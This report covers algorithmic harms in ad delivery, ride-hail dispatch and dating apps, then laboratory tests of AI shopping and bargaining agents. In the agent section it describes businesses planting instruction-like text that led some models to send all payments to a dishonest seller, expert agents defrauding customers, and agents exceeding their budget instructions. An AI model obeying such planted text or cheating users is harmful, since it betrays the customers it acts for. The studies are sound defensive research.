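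Global Witness, a campaign group, tested job advertisements on Facebook in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India, without access to the company's software. Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mainly to men and preschool teaching jobs mainly to women, according to KVIA, an American television station. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted the experiments as enough to presume discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*. Meta then had to show that its software did not discriminate, and the institute found that it had failed to. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

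### Meta's corrective system

Meta built a system to correct such inequality after settling a US government case about housing advertisements in June 2022, as the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page explains. The Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the mix Meta would expect. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. The expected mix comes from all the advertisements that Meta showed to the permitted audience in the previous 30 days. Variance is half the sum of the differences between the two mixes:

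Variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

If Meta expects equal numbers of men and women but 60% of showings go to men, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from men to women. Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for gender in 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, and for race in 81% of them.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by running each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turned the system on, and once unlabelled. None of the advertisements was for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For gender, the variance was already below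 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

The team could not see Meta's expected mix, so it used the average result of the ads that ran with the system on. This may make the system look better than it is, because any group of results lies fairly close to its own average. But the system also made audiences for very different products more alike, which the choice of baseline can't explain.

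Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seems to have much less effect. The researchers tested this with an advertisement for a hair product that tended to reach Black women. Without a label, 60–65% of the audience was Black. The housing label reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated target of 42%, but the job and credit labels reduced it only to 55–60%. The test used a single advertisement, repeated with three audiences, so the gap could be larger or smaller for real vacancies.

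With the correction system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advertisement, both groups saw it less. If the same happened with a job advertisement, the figures for men and women would move closer together, but fewer women would hear about the job.

The settlement's definition of success allows for this. It counts showings, not people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also lets Meta miss the racial target for 19% of advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Imana and colleagues use this figure to show what the rule permits. They don't claim that Meta exempts its largest customers.

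Court oversight of the system was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The paired test could show whether the system still works without that oversight. At $20 an advertisement, the 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

### A real campaign on Google

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a Google Search campaign that a US state agency was already running to advertise help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, one version of the campaign was set to get as many clicks as possible, and 55% of its showings went to men. Another was set to attract visitors who went on to use the website, and 48.6% of its showings went to men. These percentages exclude people whose gender Google could not guess.

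The gap is much smaller than for lumber jobs, but nobody designed this advertisement to reveal a gap. Men clicked on it more often, which may be why the first version favoured them. An agency that asks for clicks may not realise that this also affects who sees its advertisement.

The researchers then divided the budget between separate campaigns for men and women. In the first version, this reduced the male share of showings to 52.2%, but each showing cost more and people of unknown gender did not see the ads. In a second version that included those people, the male share was 54.7% (uncertainty range 53.3% to 56.1%). That range includes the original 55%, so the data on showings only weakly support the paper's claim that this version reduced the inequality. The new campaigns also ran for only six weeks, at a different time of year.

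### What outsiders cannot see

The most important difference between test accounts and real ones is that a new test account has almost no network. VK's software learned more from a user's network than from the profile. A real 14-year-old with 300 school friends might be shown mostly classmates, while an empty account gets popular strangers. Fairplay notes that a Meta spokesman dismissed an earlier newspaper test of teenage accounts as "an artificial experiment". The objection has some force for established users but less for a child who has just joined, because that child's account is nearly as empty as the tester's.

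Audits are also better at finding harmful suggestions than at ruling them out. If researchers check 300 independent suggestions and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of all suggestions are harmful. At that 1% rate, a service that makes a billion suggestions a day would make ten million harmful ones. Researchers can use a test account to show that Instagram suggests an adult to a teenager, but not to learn how many real teenagers accept such suggestions or what happens to them afterwards.

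Platforms limit what outsiders can test, commonly by forbidding fake accounts and automated data collection. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the group that later tested Instagram, because they had collected data on political advertising through volunteers' browsers. The law can be an obstacle too. Horwitz and Blunt note that laws on child abuse material are so broad that even investigating its open promotion is legally sensitive.

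The official reviewer of Meta's corrective system had more data than an ordinary advertiser but still depended on Meta. Meta paid the reviewer, supplied totals for each ad and gave no access to the records behind them. The reviewer could check Meta's arithmetic but had little way to check whether the totals were right. Buying test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, would have given an independent check.

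The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two more ways to get data from platforms. Very large platforms must let qualified researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because its terms barred researchers from collecting such data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks to society.

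The audits described above began before this second route opened, so none of them used it. For contact suggestions, it would mainly help researchers connect what the software showed with what people did next. They could ask how many teenagers followed an adult whom Instagram had suggested, and how many later blocked or reported that adult. They could also compare those numbers with the numbers for adults whom teenagers had found by searching, a comparison that test accounts can't provide.

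## Case reports and surveys from ride-hailing and dating

Court cases and surveys record injuries to people whom software had matched, which the experiments and audits above did not measure, but they seldom reveal the cause. When a driver assaults a passenger, the dispatch software may have sent him instead of a safer driver nearby, or the company may have failed to screen out a man who was dangerous to any passenger. The assault may also reflect the general danger of getting into a car with a stranger, which would remain however the software ranked the drivers.

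### How Uber scores a pairing

Uber uses software called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, to favour safer pairings of drivers and riders. Steel (2025) traced the software's history in *Uber’s Festering Sexual Assault Problem* for The New York Times, using sealed court records and interviews with employees. In 2016, Uber's data scientists concluded that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation described a model with 43 predictors, including the number of bars near the pickup point, past safety incidents and feedback about a "creepy driver". Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and had extended it across the United States by 2022.

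When someone requests a ride, Uber's S-RAD scores each possible pairing with a nearby driver from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a greater potential for sexual assault. Uber weighs these scores along with distance and the number of drivers and riders nearby. Uber can rank a risky pairing lower or block it. The score at which it may block a trip depends on the city and the time of day, according to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*.

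In *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025), Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, writes that when a new user requests a late-night ride from an area full of bars and clubs, for example, the software may favour experienced drivers with a good record on such trips.

S-RAD also scores drivers as riskier if they request many trips at night and on weekends, because such drivers may be looking for easy victims. This would also raise the score of a father who drives at night because he looks after his children during the day. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score ignores the driver's gender and any past complaints against the driver. That is surprising, because Uber's own research found that most offenders were men with low ratings and earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. The testimony also seems to conflict with the 2017 presentation, though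 Uber may have dropped some predictors before releasing the tool.

If Wong's description is right, a driver with two complaints and a driver with none can receive the same score, so Uber has to deal with complaints separately, by investigating or banning the driver. In December 2023, a woman in Houston told Uber that her driver had raped her in a motel. Steel reports that two earlier passengers had accused him of inappropriate comments. The case looks more like a failure of screening than of matching, because the complaints were about the driver's conduct and not his suitability for a particular rider.

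### What Uber's tests found

In the Los Angeles test, S-RAD "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of trips the software flagged. S-RAD did 15 times better than picking trips at random if it flagged 1% of them, but no better if it flagged 15%. An internal presentation a few months later called S-RAD potentially the "most effective intervention for preventing sexual assaults", which suggests that Uber's staff thought it did much better than chance.

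Predicting an assault also doesn't prevent it if the trip goes ahead, and a 2024 internal document noted that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Nilles says S-RAD has reduced the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct by 10% since its launch, but she does not explain how Uber separated this effect from those of its other safety measures.

A lawyer suing Uber suggested in a deposition that blocking the 10% of trips with the highest risk scores could prevent half of all reported assaults. At Uber's published rate of serious assaults, this would block about 140,000 trips for each report prevented. Nilles argues that blocking every late-night request from a bar would strand people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home unsafely. Her objection applies to cancelling rides, and is much weaker when Uber could send a safer driver who is a few minutes further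 away.

Steel reports that Uber experimented with assigning female drivers to female passengers and found that this made rides much safer for both. Changing the pairing can reduce the total risk even if the drivers and passengers stay the same. Suppose 100 drivers, 20 of them women, each pick up one of 100 passengers, 50 of them women. Random pairing produces about 40 trips in which a man drives a woman. If all 20 female drivers take female passengers, the number falls to 30.

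Uber delayed offering this option in the United States for years. In internal communications, it mentioned political reaction and discrimination lawsuits, which it estimated could cost more than $100 million. In July 2025, it announced a pilot in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. Nilles said the company had needed time to consider the cultural and legal questions and to make the service reliable.

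### The trip that scored 0.81

In November 2023, Jaylynn Dean, a 19-year-old who had been drinking, ordered an Uber to her hotel in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's S-RAD system gave the trip a risk score of 0.81, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area, and Uber allowed the trip without telling her the score. Dean said the driver stopped the car and raped her. Uber argued that she had consented, but the driver admitted in a deposition that she could not have consented.

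*Federal Jury Finds Uber Liable For Sexual Assault In Bellwether Litigation Verdict* (2026), a news article, describes the score as "indicating a high probability of a serious safety incident". Wong testified that reading it as a probability would be misleading, because Uber uses it only to compare trips and assess risk in real time. Uber's incident figures support that interpretation, though the company has an obvious interest in it.

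Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* lists 2,717 reports of sexual assault in the five most serious categories on about 1.8 billion trips, or roughly one per 700,000 trips. If 0.81 were the probability of such an assault, Dean's trip would have been about 570,000 times as dangerous as the average trip. If the scores were also accurate, no more than about 3,350 trips in those two years could have scored 0.81, because 81% of 3,350 is roughly the total number of reports. That is fewer than five of the 2.5 million trips taken in the country each day.

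Many victims never report an assault, but the first reading is implausible even allowing for that. If Uber heard about only one assault in ten, the limit would rise to about 46 trips a day. The hour, the pickup point and a driver's working pattern seem very unlikely to be enough to identify 46 trips that dangerous among millions.

A score can be high without the risk being high because of how engineers train such models. When an outcome is very rare, they often train on a sample that contains far more cases of it than real life does. Suppose half the trips in the sample led to an assault. A model's score can then be converted into a real risk by adjusting for the base rate, which is how common assaults are before anyone looks at the score:

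Real odds = (score ÷ (1 − score)) × base-rate odds

A score of 0.81 corresponds to odds of 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3. Multiplying that by a base rate of one in 700,000 gives a risk of about one in 160,000. This illustration doesn't describe Uber's model, but it shows how a trip can score 0.81 and still have a 99.999% chance of ending without a serious assault.

Wong's testimony also gives no reason to read 0.81 as a percentile, meaning riskier than 81% of trips. Uber used the score to rank options, so its importance in this case depends on how the other options scored. If another driver four minutes further away scored 0.45, Uber could have sent a driver it considered safer. If every available driver scored about 0.8, most of the risk came from the time and place, and changing the driver would have done little. The news reports of the trial compare 0.81 only with the late-night average, so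 they don't show whether a lower-scoring driver was available.

### How often people report assaults

Uber's published rate of serious assault reports fell by 44% between 2017–18 and 2021–22. Most of that fall came from the less severe of the five categories. Reports of unwanted kissing on a non-sexual part of the body fell from 1,164 to 338. Reports of non-consensual penetration fell from 464 to 355, but Uber also provided fewer trips, so the rate stayed at about one in five million trips. Drivers were the accused in 90% of those reports.

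These reports cover only five of the 21 categories that Uber tracks. Court records that Steel obtained show reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips from 2017 to 2022, compared with 12,522 in the published categories. Nilles says about 75% of the 400,181 were less serious, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance, and that Uber had not audited the reports. She also says some people make false reports to get refunds. The other 25% is about 100,000 reports, eight times the published total. Some of these could be mistaken or false, but the unpublished categories also include masturbation and threats of sexual violence.

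That 400,181 is about one in 16,000 of Uber's 6.3 billion trips in those years. Uber points out that more than 99.9% of trips end without any incident and that sexual violence is common in society. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether Uber's dispatch software makes trips more dangerous than they need to be.

Nobody has a complete count of sexual assaults linked to ride-hailing. *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that no federal rule requires companies to collect these figures. Police in Los Angeles recorded 40 sexual assaults with ride-hailing drivers as suspects from 2021 to 2023, but officers don't have to note that a case involved a ride-hailing service. In Chicago, all ten sexual assaults that police linked to ride-hailing or taxis from 2023 to 2025 involved ride-hailing. This doesn't show that taxis are safer, because the figures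 don't account for the number of trips of each kind.

In August 2025, Uber told The New York Times that it expected its forthcoming figures for 2023 onwards to show a lower rate of the most serious assaults than in 2017. GAO found that, as of June 2026, neither Uber nor its main rival, Lyft, had published assault counts for 2023, 2024 or 2025. S-RAD went nationwide only by 2022, so data from the missing years would be the most useful for evaluating it.

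### What the juries decided

More than 3,000 people have sued Uber in federal court over sexual assault or harassment by drivers, and others have sued in state courts. Courts are trying a few test cases, known as bellwethers, first to help both sides assess the remaining cases.

The first trial, in a California state court, concerned a woman whose driver forcibly kissed and groped her in 2016, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber’s Liability in Rider Sexual Assault Case Goes to a Jury* (2025). In September 2025, the jury found that Uber had been negligent in its general safety practices but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault, so Uber owed her nothing. Newser's *Jury Clears Uber in Landmark Driver Assault Trial* adds that Uber's head of safety testified that passengers use the service at their own risk. Uber did not test S-RAD until 2018, so the jury was not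 judging its scoring.

Dean's case was the first federal trial. On February 5, 2026, a jury in Phoenix awarded her $8.5 million under a doctrine called apparent agency, which can make a company responsible for someone who reasonably appears to work for it. The jury rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and its design defective, and awarded none of the more than $120 million she had sought in punitive damages. One juror told Courthouse News (*Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*) that the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber took him on. Dean had argued that Uber ignored earlier complaints about him. According to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*, Uber's lawyers said he had passed several background checks, and he had received five-star ratings.

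*Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026) reports that Uber said the verdict "affirms that Uber acted responsibly" and that the company plans to appeal. Under apparent agency, Uber would have been just as liable if S-RAD had scored the trip at 0.1 instead of 0.81, or had never existed, so the verdict does not mean that the jury blamed the score. The rejection of the other claims doesn't prove that the dispatch was safe either. The jurors had to decide whether Dean had proved fault, and the juror who explained the negligence finding spoke about hiring.

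In April 2026, the second federal trial ended with an award of $5,000. Compensation depends mainly on the injury each woman proved, so the difference between this award and the $8.5 million award does not show which dispatch decision was worse.

Uber settled with a Texas woman in October 2026, just before opening statements in what would have been the third federal trial, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*. A month earlier, in a case about careless driving rather than the choice of driver, an arbitrator had awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). A vehicle struck and killed her after her Uber driver pulled over beside a California highway.

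The claim most closely related to matching may be that Uber's app was defective because it did not let passengers choose a driver of the same gender. Charles Breyer, the judge in the federal cases, let passengers argue this in July 2025, according to Top Class Actions (2025). To win on this claim, a passenger would have to show that a different pairing was possible and would have been safer.

### The trips Uber left alone

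After the first two federal trials, Judge Breyer ordered Uber to disclose much more about how it dispatched each trip. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026) requires Uber to provide the trip's S-RAD score, the score's components, and the thresholds for day and night. Uber must also list the other available pairings, with the score, wait time or distance, and driver's gender for each. These details would show whether Dean's situation was closer to the example with a safer driver four minutes away or to the one in which every driver scored about 0.8. The order covers all new cases and 200 existing ones that the plaintiffs choose.

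Uber must also disclose whether each trip belonged to a "holdout group", trips on which it took no action based on the scores. If Uber chose these trips at random, they are a control group, and comparing them with other trips could separate the effect of the dispatch from the effects of screening and of riding with strangers.

The 200 cases probably can't show on their own whether S-RAD reduces assaults. Suppose 5% of all trips are in the holdout group. If S-RAD has no effect, about 10 of the 200 assaults should come from that group. If S-RAD halves the number of assaults on other trips, about 19 should. But if it reduces them by 10%, as Uber says, the expected number is 11, which is too close to 10 to tell apart. Even with 3,000 cases, the expected number would be about 166 instead of 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plaintiffs also choose the 200 cases, so the sample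 may be unrepresentative.

Uber is in a better position because it received about 67,000 reports of sexual assault or misconduct a year from 2017 to 2022. With that many, it could detect a 10% difference between the groups. It would need to check for interference, which also affects live tests of other matching systems. If S-RAD keeps a risky driver away from one late-night passenger, he becomes free to pick up someone in the holdout group. The holdout trips would then be more dangerous than trips would be without S-RAD, making S-RAD look more effective than it is.

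Some of these records may be lost. In May 2026, the court asked Uber whether it had preserved its S-RAD data, and the two sides agreed in the *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026) to give the company more time to answer.

### Dating apps and users reported for assault

Match Group owns Tinder and Hinge, two of the largest dating apps. Neither app lets users search for a stranger by name. The software chooses which profiles to show, so it contributes to every match.

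In February 2025, a team of journalists called the Dating Apps Reporting Project published an 18-month investigation of Match Group. They reported that since 2019, the company had kept a central database of users whom others had reported for rape or assault on its apps. By 2022, the company was recording hundreds of incidents a week. The journalists also found that banned users could easily open new accounts.

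The journalists' main case was Stephen Matthews, a cardiologist in Denver. A woman told Hinge in 2020 that he had raped her, but he kept meeting women through Match Group's apps until police arrested him in 2023. A jury convicted him of crimes against 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years in prison. Several women have since sued Match Group. The company told the journalists that it takes every report of misconduct seriously and removes and blocks accounts that break its rules.

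This is strong evidence of weak screening. Hinge had a specific warning about a man who was dangerous to any woman he met, and keeping him off the app would have protected them all, however it ranked profiles. The ranking may have made things worse, because if an app favours profiles that attract many likes, it will show a good-looking doctor to more women than a less popular man. Testing this would require Match Group's records of how often it showed his profile and the profiles of other men his age in Denver.

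The number of reports in the database depends on how many people use the apps, what share of them meet, what share of meetings lead to an assault and what share of victims report it, so it doesn't measure the danger of matching. A safer app with a better reporting button could record more incidents than a dangerous app whose operator ignores complaints.

### Surveys of people who met through an app

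Surveys can reach victims who never told the company or the police. Wolbers, Boxall and colleagues (2022), at the Australian Institute of Criminology, surveyed 9,987 Australians who had used a dating app or website in the previous five years. Nearly three-quarters had experienced sexual harassment, aggression or violence online from someone they met through these services, and about a third had experienced it in person.

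The researchers recruited people through online survey panels, not from a random sample of dating app users. People who join panels may differ from other users, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to finish a survey about them. But the sample was large, and even if the true rate of in-person abuse were half the reported rate, it would affect about one user in six.

This figure is not comparable with Uber's one in 700,000, because the Australian figure is the share of people affected over five years and includes harassment, while Uber's is a rate per trip and covers only reported assaults in five categories. The survey's result could come from a much smaller risk at each meeting. If each user met 20 people in five years, with a 2% risk of some kind of abuse each time, the chance of at least one bad experience would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

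The survey also has no comparison with people who met partners at work, in bars or through friends. A Utah study, *Dating App Facilitated Sexual Assault* (Valentine, Miles and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to such a comparison. It reviewed the medical records of 1,968 people who had a forensic examination after an assault by an acquaintance. In 14% of cases, the assault happened at a first meeting arranged through a dating app. About a third of these victims reported that the attacker had strangled them, a higher share than among the other victims.

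The 14% would point to extra danger only if apps arranged less than 14% of comparable meetings, and medical records can't show that. The difference in strangulation is more informative because it compares victims with other victims. Violent men may prefer apps because they can find strangers who share no friends with them. Or victims of app-arranged assaults may seek an examination only when the attack was especially violent. Neither explanation depends on how the app ranked the attacker's profile.

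Researchers could better isolate the effect of ranking by surveying users of a single app about how they found the people they met. Some apps let users browse nearby profiles as well as view suggested ones. If meetings that began with a suggestion went wrong more often than those that began with browsing, and the two groups of users were otherwise alike, the ranking would be a more likely cause.

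### Attention and race

Ranking is easier to study when the harm is unequal attention, because researchers can count messages. *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) analysed a month of messages on a dating site in four American cities. The most popular user, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 messages, or about one every half hour, day and night. Getting so many messages may be unpleasant for her and discouraging for the men she has no time to answer.

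But messages depend on users' preferences as well as on which profiles the site shows them. Men might have written to her just as often if the site had displayed profiles at random. The uneven recommendations on the Japanese app CoupLink are better evidence about the software, because the app makes them before anyone decides whether to send a like.

The same difficulty arises with race. If white users on an app mostly match with other white users, they may prefer each other, live near each other or see few profiles of anyone else. The software can also learn the preference from earlier users and apply it to new ones who don't share it.

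In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Coffee Meets Bagel, a dating app that then sent each user a few suggestions a day, tended to suggest people of the user's own ethnicity even to users who had said they had no preference. The company replied that these users still tended to prefer their own ethnicity in practice, so the software was improving their chances of a match. Although that may have been true on average, a woman who really had no preference saw fewer men of other ethnicities than she had asked for, and the men the app didn't show her had no way of knowing it.

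## Laboratory tests of AI agents that search, choose and match

Uber's dispatch software and the dating apps work from records such as past trips, profiles and likes, while a broker agent built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works from a request in ordinary words. Researchers have tested such agents mainly in invented markets, where they can repeat the same purchase hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time.

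### Filling the gaps in a request

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find "a reliable plumber, this week, not too expensive". She hasn't said whether reliable means good reviews or a criminal record check, or how much she would pay to avoid waiting a day, so the agent has to decide. It can also compare only the plumbers its searches turn up, whereas a dispatch system can compare every free driver nearby. The plumber may have an agent too, which writes whatever seems likely to win the job.

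Different models fill these gaps differently. Kireyev's *PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels. On the same choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Choices also differed between versions of one model. For a room costing about $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied that one more point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107, while those of its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, implied $500. These amounts changed with the format of the task, but the models stayed in the same order. A customer who switches to a cheaper version of an agent may therefore get a more expensive hotel for the same request.

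### A market of 400 agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them from Microsoft, had AI agents act for both customers and businesses. They ran one version with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, and a smaller one with 33 and 99. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some experiments and contractors in others. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music. The customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. At the start, it had no information about which businesses could meet the request, and the businesses had none about what the customer wanted or could afford.

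The researchers measured each customer's gain from a purchase as:

Gain = (value of the order × fit) − price paid

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and feature the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items, and it counts only if fit is 1. If a customer wants a meal from a restaurant with parking, and the meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. The customer gains $22 by buying it for $18 from a restaurant with parking, but loses $15 by buying it for $15 from one without. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains, with losses counted as negative.

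In the more realistic search condition, the agent wrote its own query and received businesses in lists of ten. In the ideal condition, it immediately received the three best matches. With their own searches, the agents built on commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5) did better than both a rule that picked at random among businesses selling the right items and a rule that picked the cheapest of those businesses without checking for features such as parking. With ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so these two had more trouble finding the right businesses than dealing with them.

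When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its 44% fall may overstate the problem. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results were no better.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. Suppose an agent writes to ten restaurants, two of which meet the request, and all ten reply with offers in random order. The first offer would be suitable 20% of the time. If the agent instead wrote to three restaurants that all met the request, the first offer would always be suitable.

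### The first offer usually wins

The researchers tested this habit separately by recording whether agents bought from the first, second or third business to make an offer. Every model favoured the first, choosing it in 60% to 100% of purchases, and most hardly ever chose the third. The paper reports that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the mildest case was below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. These percentages match nine and two purchases out of 15, so the sample may have been small.

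Taking the first offer does a customer no harm if the others are no better. In a related test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in this test, the result shows how agents choose between equal offers but is weak evidence of how much quality they would give up for speed. Still, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, and an agent that pays before the second offer arrives cannot know whether that offer is better.

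This could affect safety as well as price. A plumber whom careful customers avoid has more free time, so he may reply sooner than a better one.

List order had much less effect than speed. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose businesses at the top, middle and bottom of a short list about equally often, although the small model Qwen3-4B favoured the third. In Kireyev's newer tests, too, weak models were the main problem. Five of the 28 models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time whatever it offered, while GPT-5.4 responded to price and quality. But these models saw all the hotels at once, so the tests can't show whether a newer model would wait for a second reply.

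Stock exchanges have faced a similar race. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes auctions that treat all orders arriving within a short interval as simultaneous, so being slightly faster brings no advantage. A marketplace for agents could likewise hold offers for ten minutes and deliver them together. The delay would matter little to someone planning a new bathroom but more to someone with a burst pipe.

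### Misleading businesses and dishonest experts

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading text in their public descriptions. Some of it resembled ordinary sales talk, with false credentials, invented popularity or alarming claims about competitors. Other text was written to look like instructions to the customer's agent.

Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by attempts to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the strongest planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and ordinary salesmanship also worked, especially on the two smaller models.

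A fraudster could also lie in conversation, for example by saying that his workers had passed background checks. An agent in this market could ask about the checks but could not verify the answer.

The problem is worse when customers can't judge the work even afterwards. A driver whose mechanic replaces the gearbox may never learn that it only needed new oil. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents as both experts and customers in such markets. When the agents dealt only once and experts faced no liability, trade largely broke down because experts regularly offered deals that would lose customers money on average. When the agents dealt repeatedly, prices fell and customers returned, but experts got away with widespread fraud. The customers' agents seemed to focus mostly on prices and too little on the experts' incentives to cheat.

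Most customers also ended up with the same few experts, as one would expect from agents that share a bias. If one of those experts is dishonest, they can cheat far more customers than an expert with an ordinary share of customers could.

### When both sides negotiate through agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets and was told to get the lowest possible price. For a $1,000 product with a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $560, no price could both fit the buyer's budget and cover the wholesale cost, so the right outcome was no deal.

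The researchers tested nine models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. On price, o3 was the strongest bargainer as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned the most as a seller, with 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-3.5 sold many products at very thin margins.

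The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A customer with a weak agent might therefore gain more from meeting a different seller than from paying for a better agent. The loss depends partly on who is paired with whom, as do the risks in dispatch and friend suggestions.

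Some buyer agents broke their instructions by going over budget or paying more than the retail price, and some seller agents did so by selling below cost. Other pairs of buyers and sellers kept negotiating without reaching a deal. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions asked for the lowest price.

All nine models are now old, and stronger ones probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but newer work suggests that agents still have trouble in markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers all post the prices they will accept. Prices in these auctions normally settle near the level at which as many people want to buy as to sell. They settled less well in markets of AI agents than in markets of people. The comparison reflects poorly on the agents because,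 as Aldridge recounts, even simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss can share out goods almost as efficiently as people do. But that finding measures how efficiently goods are shared out, not how well prices settle, so it doesn't show that the AI agents did worse than random traders.

### What a description gives away

An agent needs to know about its user to choose well, but that knowledge can leak to the other side. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer's agent shop for headphones in a short conversation with a seller's agent. Some buyers' agents received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights, but no budget. Others received a budget and strict orders to keep it secret. A separate AI system then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. The researchers had set the true maximum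 at one of six levels from $50 to $500.

When the buyer's agent had a description of the customer, a $100 rise in the true limit raised the estimate by $100 on average. When it had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only $21. The average error was $48 for descriptions and $92 for secret budgets. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation reduced the $100 increase only to $93. The agent's questions and the features it prioritized were enough to indicate the customer's limit, so instructing it to keep certain facts secret would not solve the problem.

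The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular spending levels, so the test shows that an AI system can infer those levels from the descriptions. It may do worse with real people, such as a consultant who hates spending money. But even a wrong guess could cost that consultant money if the seller used it to set a price.

The same leak could expose more than a budget. An agent looking for a companion for a recently widowed man might ask questions that suggest he is lonely, which could help a fraudster target him. Alavi and Nozari tested only headphones, so their results don't show whether this happens.

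### Stable matching and honest rankings

In the tests above, each agent searched or bargained for itself. A central system can instead collect everyone's preferences and apply one rule to make all the matches at once. Aldridge points out that existing technical standards for agents cover tools, payment and identity, but include no rule for deciding who gets something scarce. Economists have studied such rules for decades, mostly for schools and hospitals.

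Suppose Dora, Eli and Finn are applying to a bakery, a garage and a library, each of which has one job. Everyone ranks the other side:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Bakery | Garage | Library |
| Eli | Bakery | Garage | Library |
| Finn | Garage | Bakery | Library |
| Bakery | Dora | Eli | Finn |
| Garage | Eli | Finn | Dora |
| Library | Dora | Eli | Finn |

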